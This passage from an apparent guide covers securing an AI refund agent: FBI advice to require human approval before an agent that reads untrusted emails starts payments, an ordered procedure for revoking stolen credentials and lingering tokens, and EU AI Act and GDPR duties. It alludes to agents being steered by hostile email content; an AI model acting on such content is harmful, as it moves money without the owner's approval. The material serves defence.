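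The FBI also wants to bar systems that read untrusted emails from starting payments without a person's approval. That would end the refund agent's automatic ten-dollar refunds. This seems stricter than the risk requires for a shop with a low daily cap and refunds that can go only to the original card, but it is a sensible starting point for an agent that can pay anyone.

### Revoking access completely

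When several credentials may be exposed, the shop should start with those that an intruder could use to get more. That means the staff logins to the management interfaces first, then the mailbox, through which somebody could reset other passwords. The database and payments credentials come next. The model key can wait a few minutes if it has a spending limit, although it should go first if the thief is already using it. For each credential, the work then follows roughly this order:

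1. **Block it where it works.** The model provider or payments company has to cancel the key. Deleting the shop's copy changes nothing for a thief who has another.
2. **End live sessions.** The shop cancels any tokens that the intruder obtained with the credential.
3. **Remove what the intruder added.** METR's attacker had put a new login credential on the server. According to the FBI, ARTEX users have created accounts and added credentials to existing OAuth applications.
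4. **Isolate and copy the machine.** A copy made before anyone wipes the disk preserves the evidence.
5. **Close the hole, then issue new credentials.** If the shop does this the other way round, the intruder can steal the replacements. Every other secret on the machine needs replacing too.

METR also told the AI provider whose models the thief was using, and kept it informed. A provider can search its records for signs of the same thief on other customers' accounts.

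The second step is easy to miss, because a token can outlast the key that produced it. Many services check only a token's signature and expiry time, without checking the login server for changes. Suppose a thief uses the refund agent's key at 11:59 to get a token that lasts an hour, and the shop deletes the key at noon. The token still works until 12:59, which is long enough for about 26,000 more calls at Case A's speed. On AWS, temporary credentials for a role can last up to twelve hours, depending on the settings.

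The shop can shorten the gap by issuing tokens that last only a few minutes, but must then renew them more often. Or each service can check every token it receives with the login server. Revocation then takes effect almost at once, but every call takes a little longer, and all calls fail if the login server is down. AWS also lets an account owner add a rule that blocks a role's sessions issued before a chosen time.

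### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires some logging, security measures and incident reporting. The duties depend on the type of AI and on whether a company develops it (a provider) or uses it at work (a deployer).

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |
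| Track serious incidents and report them without undue delay | The same providers | 2 August 2025 |
| Build the system so that it records events automatically | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Keep the logs under their control for at least six months | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Make the system resistant to outsiders who try to alter its use or output | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
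| Report serious incidents, normally within 15 days | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |

Only the first two duties in the table are in force. They cover the most capable models, and the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

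The high-risk duties were due to start that day, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. The reporting deadline is shorter for deaths (ten days) and for serious disruption of critical infrastructure (two days).

A stolen model key would rarely count as a serious incident, even if the thief ran up a large bill. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Handling refunds isn't on the high-risk list, so the Act probably doesn't require the shop to keep logs. If an intruder copied its customers' letters, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation would apply.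 It gives a company 72 hours after discovering a breach of personal data to notify the authorities, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.
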